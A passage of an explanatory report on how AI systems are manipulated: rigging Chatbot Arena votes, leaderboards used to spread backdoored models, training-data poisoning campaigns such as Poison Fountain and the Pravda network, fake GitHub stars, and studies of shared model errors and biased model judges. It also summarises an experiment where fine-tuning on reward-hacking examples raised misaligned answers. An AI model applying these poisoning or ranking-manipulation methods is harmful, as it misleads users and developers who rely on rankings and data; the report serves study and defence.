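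*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that reversing three of the same arena votes, or adding nine, would also change the leader. The nine added votes had to come from battles between particular models, but Arena's visitors can't choose which models they get. Random changes barely affected the order, so a few careless voters do much less harm than someone who knows which votes would change the ranking.

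Those results don't account for the margin of error around each score. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required one model to overtake another by more than their combined margins of error, it took about 13 times as many vote changes on average. A ranking that reported close models as tied would therefore be considerably harder to rig, although fewer than 50 changes were still enough to alter the ranking in some of the arena datasets. Removing a model can have a larger effect than changing votes. When they deleted the most influential model and all its battles, 28 of the other models changed rank, one of them by ten places.

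### The dispute over private testing

Developers also have legitimate ways to influence their rankings, and some may have had more access to them than others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) accused Chatbot Arena of favouring a handful of companies, which could test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. One company had tested 27 versions. In a passage quoted by Willison, a programmer and blogger, the researchers say they began the study after their own model, Aya Expanse, seemed to appear in fewer battles than its commercial rivals.

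Picking the best of many private scores exploits luck in the same way as entering copies, except that the public never sees the losing versions. Singh and colleagues argued that this could add 100 points or more to a score. Arena replied that this figure came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the amount of random variation arbitrarily. It called the effect minimal, estimating that choosing among 50 versions with 3,000 votes would add about 11 points and that the advantage would disappear as new votes came in. But if models near the top are about three points apart, 11 points could move a model up three or four places until enough new votes arrive.

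They also disagreed about what happened when the researchers entered identical copies of a model and got different scores, such as 1,069 and 1,054. Arena correctly said that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores were consistent with equal quality. But Arena's ranking did not allow ties as of early 2026, according to Hays and colleagues, so chance differences can still decide which model ranks higher.

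Arena replied to the concern about access that any developer could test as many versions as its systems could handle, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that large laboratories test more models because they make more. Giving every developer the same permission still favours companies with more versions to test. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), continues to let developers test several versions privately. Arena now labels a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after release, and it publishes a list of retired models.

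The policy also requires developers who give Arena a model for public preview to confirm in writing that they will release the same model. In April 2025, Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 tuned to appeal to voters, and it came second. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users found the public release lacked that version's expressive, emoji-filled style, and that the platform tightened its rules.

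### Votes and questions as material for other models

Manipulating a ranking can also affect how models are trained and tested. Arena releases some of its data to the public and, under its current policy, gives developers conversations from tests of their unreleased models to help improve them. An attacker who floods the site with questions that suit one model could therefore influence what other developers train on. Fleisig and colleagues warn that a test built from those questions would also favour similar models, even if nobody tampered with it.

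Singh and colleagues reported that training on arena data improved a model's results by 112% on Arena-Hard, a fixed test of 500 questions with a language model as the judge. Arena objected that this isn't evidence about the live ranking, which uses human voters. The result still suggests that arena data can change a model enough to affect its score on a related test.

Rigged votes are probably a weaker threat to training than to rankings. The 3,127 votes that moved a model from fifth to first in a simulation were about 0.2% of the 1.7 million votes cast there, less than the 0.5% that corrupted a reward model in Rando and Tramèr's experiment. They would be a larger share of a small public sample, but they would most likely teach a reward model to prefer one chatbot's style rather than plant a hidden behaviour. No one has trained a model on rigged arena votes to test this.

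### Spreading malicious models through rankings

An attacker could also use a ranking to get people to download a model that contains a backdoor. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* describes how an attacker could push such a model up a ranking by training it on public test questions or by rigging the votes. The researchers built harmful models for text generation, speech, images and embeddings, which are numerical summaries of text used in search. The models still performed well enough to rank highly.

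The attacker can alter a popular model instead of building a good one from scratch. Many people download modified versions of well-known models, such as ones compressed to run on cheaper computers, so the attacker can pass the altered model off as one of these. In May 2025, modified models accounted for about 38% of the downloads of text-generation models on Hugging Face. An individual's compressed version of a small Microsoft model had 304,000 downloads that month, compared with 316,000 for Microsoft's original. Thirteen of the 24 rankings the researchers examined accepted outside submissions.

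The download figures show that many people trust models from unknown uploaders, but they don't show that rankings led people to those models. If several companies chose the same poisoned model because it topped a ranking, all their products would contain the same backdoor. Companies that build products on open models are the most likely victims, since the largest developers train their own.

### From past votes to a live platform

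None of the vote-rigging studies tried to move a model on the live ranking, because that would have misled the public. The closest to a live test was the experiment in which Singh and colleagues entered identical copies of a model, which involved no false votes.

The simulations therefore count only the fake votes that end up in the ranking. An attacker would have to cast more, depending on how many the platform removes. If it removed nine in ten, moving the fifth-placed model to first would take about 31,000 votes and two million interactions instead of 3,127 and 206,000. Nobody outside Arena knows what proportion of fake votes it removes, and the figure may vary widely between a crude bot and a group of paid volunteers.

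Past votes are of little use for estimating how many votes it takes to rig a public ranking. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the public arena data do not identify voters and that one person may have cast many of the votes. Researchers therefore can't use the data to test a defence that relies on a user's account or voting history. They also can't be sure that the votes they treat as genuine are free of earlier manipulation.

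The live ranking has also grown since these votes, which makes established models harder to move. But a fake campaign would be easier to hide among the tens of millions of people who, by Arena's count, now visit each month. New models may be the easiest targets. Arena can list one after as few as 1,000 votes, and it often shows new models more frequently than others, so an attacker would wait less for each chance to vote on them.

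## Recorded attempts on real AI systems and reputation scores

People outside research have also tried to feed false material to AI systems. They include critics of the industry, pranksters and the operators of a network of pro-Russian websites. In most recorded successes, a chatbot apparently found the material by live search. Nobody has shown that any of these campaigns changed what a commercial model learned in training.

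### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, the activist service whose output Zhang and colleagues ran through several developers' filters, came to public attention in January 2026. Its founders regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", according to a statement quoted in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026). An unnamed insider told The Register, a technology news site, that the people behind Poison Fountain work for major American AI companies. The insider called the service a weapon and argued that no other option was left now that the technology had spread worldwide.

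Website owners who join the project direct AI crawlers to the service, which produces new text or code for every request. The text is about as unreliable as the code. Zhang and colleagues found errors in about 70% of the text documents they checked by hand, and an invented fact in about 42%. Six language models given the same checklist were poor at finding the errors. Their agreement with the human checkers was between 0.16 and 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.92 among the humans.

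Very little of this material has turned up in data that outsiders can search. Common Crawl's six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, each covering billions of pages, contained 14 documents from the service's own address. The archive had no record of one independent site that had joined the project. The true number may be higher, because the researchers could check only publicly named sites, and searching for known passages can't find text that is new every time.

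Still, 14 documents are far too few to do the general damage that Poison Fountain is meant to cause, which depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned. Even 250 would probably not be enough, because the 250 documents that planted backdoors in experiments all taught the same response, while Poison Fountain's errors vary. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on Poison Fountain's output, and no one else has published a measurement of its effect on a model.

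The project also seems to depend heavily on its developer, who wrote 54% of the posts in its Reddit forum. Claims that the poison works appeared in 40% of the forum's threads and doubts in 16%.

Artists have a more popular tool, Nightshade, which subtly alters pictures so that an image generator trained on them learns the wrong associations. It had 250,000 downloads within five days of its release in January 2024. Downloads indicate interest in the tool, but they don't measure how many altered pictures ended up in training data.

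### False pages found by live search

In 2026, members of a Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, after Vice President JD Vance bit him. For a while, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary gave the same date and cause of death to people who asked whether Trump was dead, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The group started in January and had 46,000 followers by August.

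Live search is a much likelier explanation for the false claim than the one AdNews gives, that the language model had absorbed it. The summary is part of a search engine, the supposed death was recent, and the answer had apparently been corrected by the time the article came out in August. The article doesn't mention any other company's assistant making the same mistake.

Reddit took no action against the group because it considered the posts obvious satire. A spokesperson said recent improvements to Reddit's defences had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments, a figure that covers inauthentic content of all kinds.

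One false page can fool several companies' products. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, by the security expert Schneier, describes a technology journalist who spent 20 minutes writing an article on his own website about the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a championship that doesn't exist, and leading chatbots were repeating this less than 24 hours later. Despite the title, the speed suggests that the chatbots found the page through live search, because companies don't retrain their main models overnight.

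Nobody else had written about the journalist's subject. Researchers call a topic on which reliable sources have published little or nothing a data void. The dispute over Russian propaganda also centres on data voids.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that have republished material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators since April 2022. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, but hardly anyone seems to read them. One of its English-language sites had 955 visitors a month. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, suggested that the articles were really intended for AI models, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

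The next month, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested the idea in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). It gave ten chatbots 15 false claims that the network had spread, presenting each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. All ten chatbots repeated at least one claim. Six repeated the false claim that President Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's social network in Ukraine, where it had never been available.

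Only 56 of the answers, or 12%, linked to one of the network's false stories. Because the network copies its stories from elsewhere, a chatbot could have picked up the same claims from Russian state media or social networks. The audit had no comparison group of similar claims that the network hadn't published, so it couldn't show how much difference the network made.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got much lower figures. In April 2025 they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, running each four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site, usually while disputing the claim or calling it unverified. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

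They objected that NewsGuard had not published all its prompts, had chosen obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and had counted some answers as misinformation even though they flagged a claim as doubtful. NewsGuard's scoring rules do count an answer as misinformation if it repeats a claim "only with a caveat urging caution". Differences in prompt wording and scoring may explain much of the gap between 33% and 5%.

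Alyukov and colleagues concluded that data voids explained the references to Pravda sites better than grooming did. All 34 references appeared in replies to narrow prompts, which were either taken from the earlier audit or closely matched to stories that only the network had published. None appeared in replies to the three prompts about well-known claims that major news outlets had debunked. The researchers argued that if grooming had worked, the references should have appeared across all kinds of prompts.

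That is good evidence about search but weak evidence about training. A model could repeat a claim it had learned from a Pravda page without naming the page. Almost all the references came from Copilot, yet Gemini gave about two-thirds of the answers that supported a false claim. Gemini's mistakes may have come from training data, from other websites or from a tendency to agree with the question. The study also used only 13 prompts, all in English.

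The two explanations are compatible. A propagandist can look for data voids to fill or create one by inventing a story that no one else has covered, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids may be artificial.

Later audits show that the results depend strongly on the questions. GDI, an organisation that tracks disinformation, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics chosen for having little or no mainstream coverage (*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, 2026). According to InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), the British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. In *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies studied which sources four AI assistants cited in answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election.

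| Audit | Systems | Answers | What the auditors counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 10 | 450 | Repeated a false claim | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 4 | 416 | Supported a false claim | 5% |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA | 5 | 3,000 | Supported or amplified the outlet's claims | About one in six |
| GDI | 2 | 256 | Repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites | 70% and 71% |
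| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 4 | 18,263 | Cited sources that hostile states own or influence | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |

The 70% rate is for the hardest questions and the 5% rate is for a mixture, so the two figures don't show that chatbots have become worse. The Latvian figures count all citations, including any that an assistant gave in order to rebut the source. They did not rise as the election approached, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants search. Russian-speaking and Latvian-speaking voters could therefore get answers from very different sources.

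### Pravda articles in training data

The best evidence for the training route is still that DFRLab found the network's pages in Common Crawl. DFRLab concluded that training data "has already been compromised", but its results do not fully support this, since Llama 3.1 did not reproduce the network's articles.

At least one developer has removed the network on purpose. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes an open model for European languages, reports that its makers excluded domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda sites, and also filtered Russian text by topic. NewsGuard points out that blocking domains has limits because the network keeps adding new ones and its stories remain available from the sources it copied.

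The audits can't show whether any of the network's claims reached the models through training data, because the chatbots tested could search the web and may have found the claims there. In a better experiment, researchers would turn search off and ask about claims that appeared only on the network's sites. They would compare models whose training data ended before a claim first appeared with models whose data ended afterwards. If only the later models repeated the claim, training would be the likely cause.

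### Upvotes, stars and links

An attacker can also try to influence which material developers choose. Developers have used popularity scores to help select training data since the early large language models. GPT-2's training text came from web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three. A post starts with a score of one, so two more votes could be enough. The Pile, an open corpus from 2020, took its code from GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. For its first Llama model, in 2023, Meta kept web pages that resembled the ones Wikipedia cites.

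Upvotes influence DCLM less directly. Its quality filter learned partly from high-scoring posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Someone who rigged enough of those votes could change which pages the filter kept across the whole corpus, without adding any text to them. They would have to rig votes on a great many posts, though, because the filter learns from a large number of examples.

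Stars may not be worth rigging for this purpose. In tests for SantaCoder, an open programming model from 2023, training only on code from repositories with at least five stars made the model significantly worse.

These scores are easy to manipulate. Hao He and colleagues searched GitHub's records from 2019 to 2024 for suspicious patterns and identified about six million stars that were probably fake. The practice surged in 2024. Most of the fake stars promoted short-lived repositories containing malware or phishing, but some went to AI projects. A short-lived repository can enter training data only if a developer copies it before it disappears.

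Fake votes can attract real ones too. In a 2013 experiment on a news site, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments an upvote as soon as they appeared. The comments' final ratings were 25% higher on average, because later readers tended to follow the first vote. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect because other readers corrected them.

The Pravda network has gained links from respected sites, whether or not it sought them. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found its pages among Wikipedia's sources and in Community Notes, the corrections that X users add to one another's posts. A filter that treats Wikipedia's references as examples of good pages could therefore learn from propaganda, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

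People who rig votes may not have AI training in mind. Zhang and colleagues found supporters of AI on Reddit calling for coordinated voting against their opponents. Any resulting distortion in Reddit scores would still affect a developer who later used them to select training data.

No published study appears to have traced the effect of fake stars or upvotes on a trained model. A first step would need fairly few resources. Researchers could count the GitHub repositories that passed a threshold, such as The Pile's 100 stars, only because of suspected fake stars. They could then train two small models, one with those repositories and one without.

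### Why a successful attack might go unnoticed

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that training data are clean, because outsiders can't inspect most training data. Companies that run commercial crawlers don't publish what they collect. Researchers could find the one crawler-trap page in FineWeb only because FineWeb is public and they knew which pages to look for.

A backdoor can also stay hidden after a model's release. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a report for an Israeli security institute, Hershkovitz (2026) warns that an attacker could plant a behaviour that stays dormant until a crisis.

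Testing a poisoned dataset by itself may not reveal the harm it can do when mixed with clean data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, trained a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, each with an instruction that the only goal was to satisfy the grading program. The model's rate of misaligned answers to other questions stayed at about 7%. They then added clean examples with an ordinary instruction until only 20% of the data was poisoned. The rate rose to 16% when the grading instruction was present and did not change with an ordinary instruction.

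Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that a model trained only on the poisoned examples associates the bad behaviour with the task, because the task and the instruction always occur together. Clean examples show the same kind of task without the bad behaviour, so the model learns to associate the behaviour with the instruction instead. A developer might therefore test a supplier's dataset separately, find nothing wrong, and then unknowingly create the backdoor by mixing in good data. Clarke and colleagues showed this only in small models, with datasets they had built for the purpose.

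A claim of success is no better evidence than the absence of one. John Mark Dougan, an American who produces propaganda in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". NewsGuard treated its own results as confirmation of this, but Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Some auditors also have a commercial interest. NewsGuard sells AI companies data on false claims, and GDI, which compiles lists of disinformation sites for advertisers, suggests a similar list as a remedy. Their figures may still be right, but these interests are a reason to check how they chose their questions.

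Lists of known attacks also need careful reading, because they can include research. Hershkovitz presents four prominent real-world cases, but two of them were research: a 2018 study on doses of the drug warfarin, and work by Carlini and colleagues on Wikipedia and LAION. A third is the Pravda network.

The fourth is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. Some of those messages came from a feature that repeated what a user typed. Tay's users wanted everyone to see what they had done, as did the people behind the stories about rabies and hot dogs, whereas someone who had planted a useful backdoor would have good reason to keep it secret.

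## Do models from different developers make the same mistakes?

Anyone can collect a model's ordinary mistakes, whereas a backdoor may stay hidden for years. Researchers have compared the mistakes of hundreds of models to see whether models from different companies tend to get the same questions wrong. If they do, several competing products give less protection against a shared fault than they seem to. Much of this research builds on a theory about firms that use the same software to hire people.

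### How a more accurate algorithm can make everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without an unexpected shock, whereas the comparison with farming suggests that monoculture is harmless until something like a new crop disease arrives. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same candidates. One firm, picked at random, hires its favourite, and the other then hires its favourite among those left. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own staff or an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, including the same mistakes.

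Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. The staff's rankings are partly random, and each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely. For the algorithm, each wrong pair multiplies the likelihood by 0.46, so it puts the best candidate first 59.8% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the staff. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

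| The firm uses | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| The algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and average 6.18. They would have averaged 6.21 if both had relied on their own staff. The firm that hires second bears the loss, because with a shared ranking it has to take the second choice on a list that may be wrong. An independent ranking might not have repeated the mistake.

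Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the staff and has this effect:

1. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list is still better, on average, than the second choice on the same list.
2. The firm that hires second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

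The loss in the example is only about half a percent. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), co-written by one of the two researchers who proved the theorem, argues that monoculture is less of a problem than many scholars suppose. It describes the loss in the theorem as modest and limited to particular conditions. It also cites a later result that if firms can choose their own methods, the total value of their hires is always at least half of the best possible total, and often much closer to the best.

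Hedden and Raghavan also object that the theorem assumes the firms' own evaluators make independent mistakes. People share biases, and algorithms often learn from overlapping data. Avoiding the shared algorithm helps less when the alternatives make similar mistakes. In their simulations, letting each firm use its own ranking did better than one ordinary shared ranking, but a shared ranking that averaged all the firms' estimates did best.

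AI developers don't compete for a fixed group of candidates, so the theorem applies to them only by analogy. But they face a similar incentive, because each gains by training on the best available dataset and none is penalized for making the industry's models more alike.

### Shared data and shared models

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widened the idea of monoculture from using the same algorithm to using similar ones. They proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which predicts that systems built from the same data or models will fail the same people more often. They measured this with a ratio:

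homogenization = share of people whom every model fails ÷ product of the models' failure rates

If two models each fail 10% of people independently, both will fail 1%. If both in fact fail 3%, the ratio is 3.

Their test of shared data used loan records, census responses and a third dataset. The researchers trained a separate model for each of several tasks, such as predicting whether someone had a job and whether they had health insurance. In one version, all the models learned from the same people's records, while in the other, each learned from a different random sample of the same dataset. Sharing records generally raised the ratio, although in some cases it made no difference or lowered it. Error rates were almost identical in the two versions, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the effect.

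The difference disappeared as the samples grew, because two large samples from one source contain much the same patterns. By that logic, a developer that crawls the web itself may still learn the web's common errors.

The results for shared models were inconsistent. Bommasani and colleagues adapted two foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers customise for many tasks. In the image tests, models had to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Contrary to the hypothesis, models based on the shared foundation model failed together less often than models trained from scratch. The researchers suspect that the models trained from scratch all learned quirks of the small celebrity dataset, while the foundation model's much broader training protected against this.

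In the language tests, the models failed together most when developers left the foundation model unchanged and added only a simple classifier, as the hypothesis predicted. But a method that kept 99.92% of the original weights gave about the same result as one that adjusted all of them, so the number of parts two models share is a poor guide to how similar their failures will be.

These were small models doing different tasks, whereas rival chatbots do the same ones. To learn about those, researchers had to compare finished products.

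### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford University's HELM. They also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions.

Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are right. To avoid counting this as similarity, Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree 33% of the time.

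| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Some of the agreement was between related models, such as two versions of Meta's Llama. But a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

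More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, two models that were both one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models. Coming from the same company added only two points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, high accuracy added five points, slightly less than a shared company or a shared architecture did.

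Errors in the tests' answer keys could explain part of this. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of questions. A model that scores 60% has 40% of its answers marked wrong, so the faulty questions account for at most 3 in 40 of its apparent mistakes. For a model that scores 90%, they could account for 3 in 10. Two excellent models would then seem to share many errors on questions that both had answered correctly.

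*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Its measure of similarity adjusts for accuracy and accounts for how confident a model is in each option. The study sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group.

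Similar mistakes also make it harder for one model to check another. When Goel and colleagues used nine models as judges, all nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). Developers who use another company's model as a second check may therefore find it less independent than they expect, and those who use model judges to make preference data could train new models to repeat mistakes the judges miss.

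Kim and colleagues simulated the effect on job applicants. Each firm picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that model ranked highest. If 20 firms chose independently, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview, but in the simulation about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and good judges would also agree to reject them, so the 20% isn't a measure of shared error. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested 50 models on six prediction tasks. They found that the models were similar but rarely all failed the same person.

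### Forecasts by three companies' models

Multiple-choice tests limit the ways a model can be wrong. For *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), Spiro instead asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The questions came from Metaculus, a website where people make forecasts. Newer models have since replaced all three.

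The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and the two pairs that included Gemini had correlations of about 0.75 and 0.74. A correlation of 1 means that errors rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The results barely changed when Spiro left out 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. He concluded that the three models amount to a single forecaster with some random variation.

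That conclusion is too strong, because of how he defined an error:

error = forecast probability − outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not)

A model's error is its forecast minus the outcome, so two models' errors on the same events are correlated even if their forecasts have nothing in common. If two people each tossed a coin to choose between forecasts of 30% and 70%, and half the events happened, the correlation between their errors would be 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86, which is higher than for any pair of models in the study. Spiro compares his figures with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions.

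His other results are more informative. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. To see whether this bias was spreading to people, he looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but only about as much as one would expect from people learning more about the true outcome. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated. Metaculus users also forecast much better than the models and had little reason to copy them.

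Spiro also compared the bias across five topics. Before ChatGPT's release, people overestimated much the same topics as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87. The models may have learned the bias from what people had written, though five topics are too few to be sure. After the release, the resemblance disappeared, whereas it would have grown if people were picking up the models' bias.

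### Hard questions are hard for everyone

To say that models agree too much, researchers need to know how much independent models would agree. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that the usual baselines underestimate this. The criticism comes from within the field, since Garg co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues and Raghavan helped prove the 2021 theorem.

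Suppose two unrelated models answer 100 questions, half of them easy and half hard. Each model has a 10% chance of getting each easy question wrong and a 70% chance of getting each hard one wrong.

| | 50 easy questions | 50 hard questions | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per model | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Questions both get wrong by chance | 0.5 | 24.5 | 25 |

A researcher who knew only that each model was wrong 40% of the time would expect both to be wrong on 16 questions (0.4 × 0.4 × 100). Both were actually wrong on 25. The extra nine come entirely from the mixture of easy and hard questions, but the researcher could mistake them for strong evidence of monoculture.

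Looking only at questions that both models get wrong doesn't solve the problem, because some wrong answers are more common than others. Suppose that on every question one wrong option made up three-quarters of the mistaken answers and the other two made up an eighth each. Two unrelated models would then choose the same wrong answer 59% of the time when both were wrong (0.75² + 2 × 0.125²), almost exactly the rate Kim and colleagues found on HELM.

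Jo and colleagues reanalysed both leaderboards with a method from educational testing, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together:

P(correct) = Φ(a × θ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the total into a probability. Applying the formula to each answer option separately also accounted for tempting wrong answers. Most of the excess agreement then disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

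But this method can also hide real monoculture. If every model has learned the same falsehood, they will all get a question about it wrong, and the formula will treat that question as difficult. Jo and colleagues showed this effect with 40 closely related models that predicted people's incomes. The models seemed independent when analysed by themselves, and their similarity appeared only when the researchers added models of other kinds, which got different questions wrong. OpenAI's models on HELM showed the same pattern.

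Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain any amount of agreement as coincidence. They recommend choosing a baseline for theoretical reasons and checking whether the conclusion holds with other reasonable ones. For HELM, they could not tell whether the models were independent or all so alike that the method couldn't detect their similarity. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models fell into two groups that seemed to reflect who had made them and how, rather than what they were good at. They take this as evidence of some monoculture, though it may apply more to models with a common origin than to models from rival companies.

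A later study, Tieman and Markou's *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), still found more agreement than expected among 38 models tested on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, average excess agreement ranged from about 0.17 for the pairs whose writing was most alike to 0.09 for those whose writing differed most. They measured similarity in writing by how much space a file-compression program could save by compressing two models' answers together. Similarity in the meaning of the answers predicted excess agreement much less well.

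Tieman and Markou's baseline accounts for tempting wrong answers but not fully for question difficulty, because it uses each model's overall error rate. Under this baseline, the nine extra failures in the example above would still count as evidence of a connection. Some of the excess agreement they found may therefore be due to question difficulty.

The format of a test can also create shared errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for patterns in the mistakes of 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which remained when Ali moved the answers to different letters. This pattern depended on a single small model, and only a weaker pattern remained when that model was excluded.

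Models are less likely to make the same mistake by chance in open-ended tasks, where they can invent many possible names, than on questions with three wrong options. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) studied the nonexistent components that models refer to in code written in the programming language Rust. More than one model invented the same name in 55% of cases for modules, which are named units of code, but in only 25% for other components. Models may still arrive at the same obvious name separately.

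### Possible causes

The evidence suggests that models from different developers make some of the same mistakes, but it is uncertain how many more they share than independent models would, and even less clear that shared data is the reason. In the studies above, only Bommasani and colleagues changed whether models shared training data while keeping everything else the same, and their models were not chatbots. The other studies compared finished models that differ in many ways.

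The Rust study suggests that gaps in pretraining data lead models to invent the same modules, but it didn't test this. Preference training is another possible cause, and the title of *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) names it as the cause. Goel and colleagues found that the link between capability and similar mistakes was stronger in instruction-tuned models, which is consistent with training after pretraining being a cause. They doubt that a different architecture alone would make models more diverse. Developers may also train on answers from the same older model, or on data that the same model has judged.

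Models' mistakes could become more alike as the models improve, even if the models share nothing but the subject they are learning. Better models make fewer careless mistakes, so their remaining mistakes are more likely to involve questions that are difficult, misleading or wrongly marked. Goel and colleagues found that mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, which counts against difficulty as the main explanation but doesn't rule out faulty answer keys.

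*HalluScore* (2026), a test of how often models make up facts, seems to show the opposite. Many models failed on the same questions, but the failures of stronger models such as GPT-5 were more distinctive. However, it reports raw overlap without a baseline, so stronger models may share fewer mistakes simply because they make fewer.

The cause of shared errors determines what a developer could do about them. Choosing other data should help if the errors come from a shared dataset, but a separate crawl will contain them too if they come from what people commonly believe and write. Developers might instead train models to avoid one another's mistakes, and *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) examines the theoretical limits of doing so.

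### Ordinary mistakes and planted ones

Even a reliable measure of shared mistakes would be weak evidence of how poison spreads. A common misconception appears on thousands of pages, so it can reach every developer by many routes, but a few hundred planted documents may get through one developer's filters and not another's. Two models could therefore share most of their ordinary mistakes and still respond completely differently to the same attack.

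Models could also share a backdoor and still look independent on every benchmark in this section. The DyePack experiment showed that models from different companies can learn the same backdoors from one test. To detect a shared backdoor, researchers would have to know the trigger and then compare the models' answers when it is present.

Planted claims are easier to look for because they need no trigger. Several chatbots have repeated the same planted claims, but the studies of shared mistakes don't show whether the chatbots would have done so without live search.

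## Detecting coordinated fake ratings

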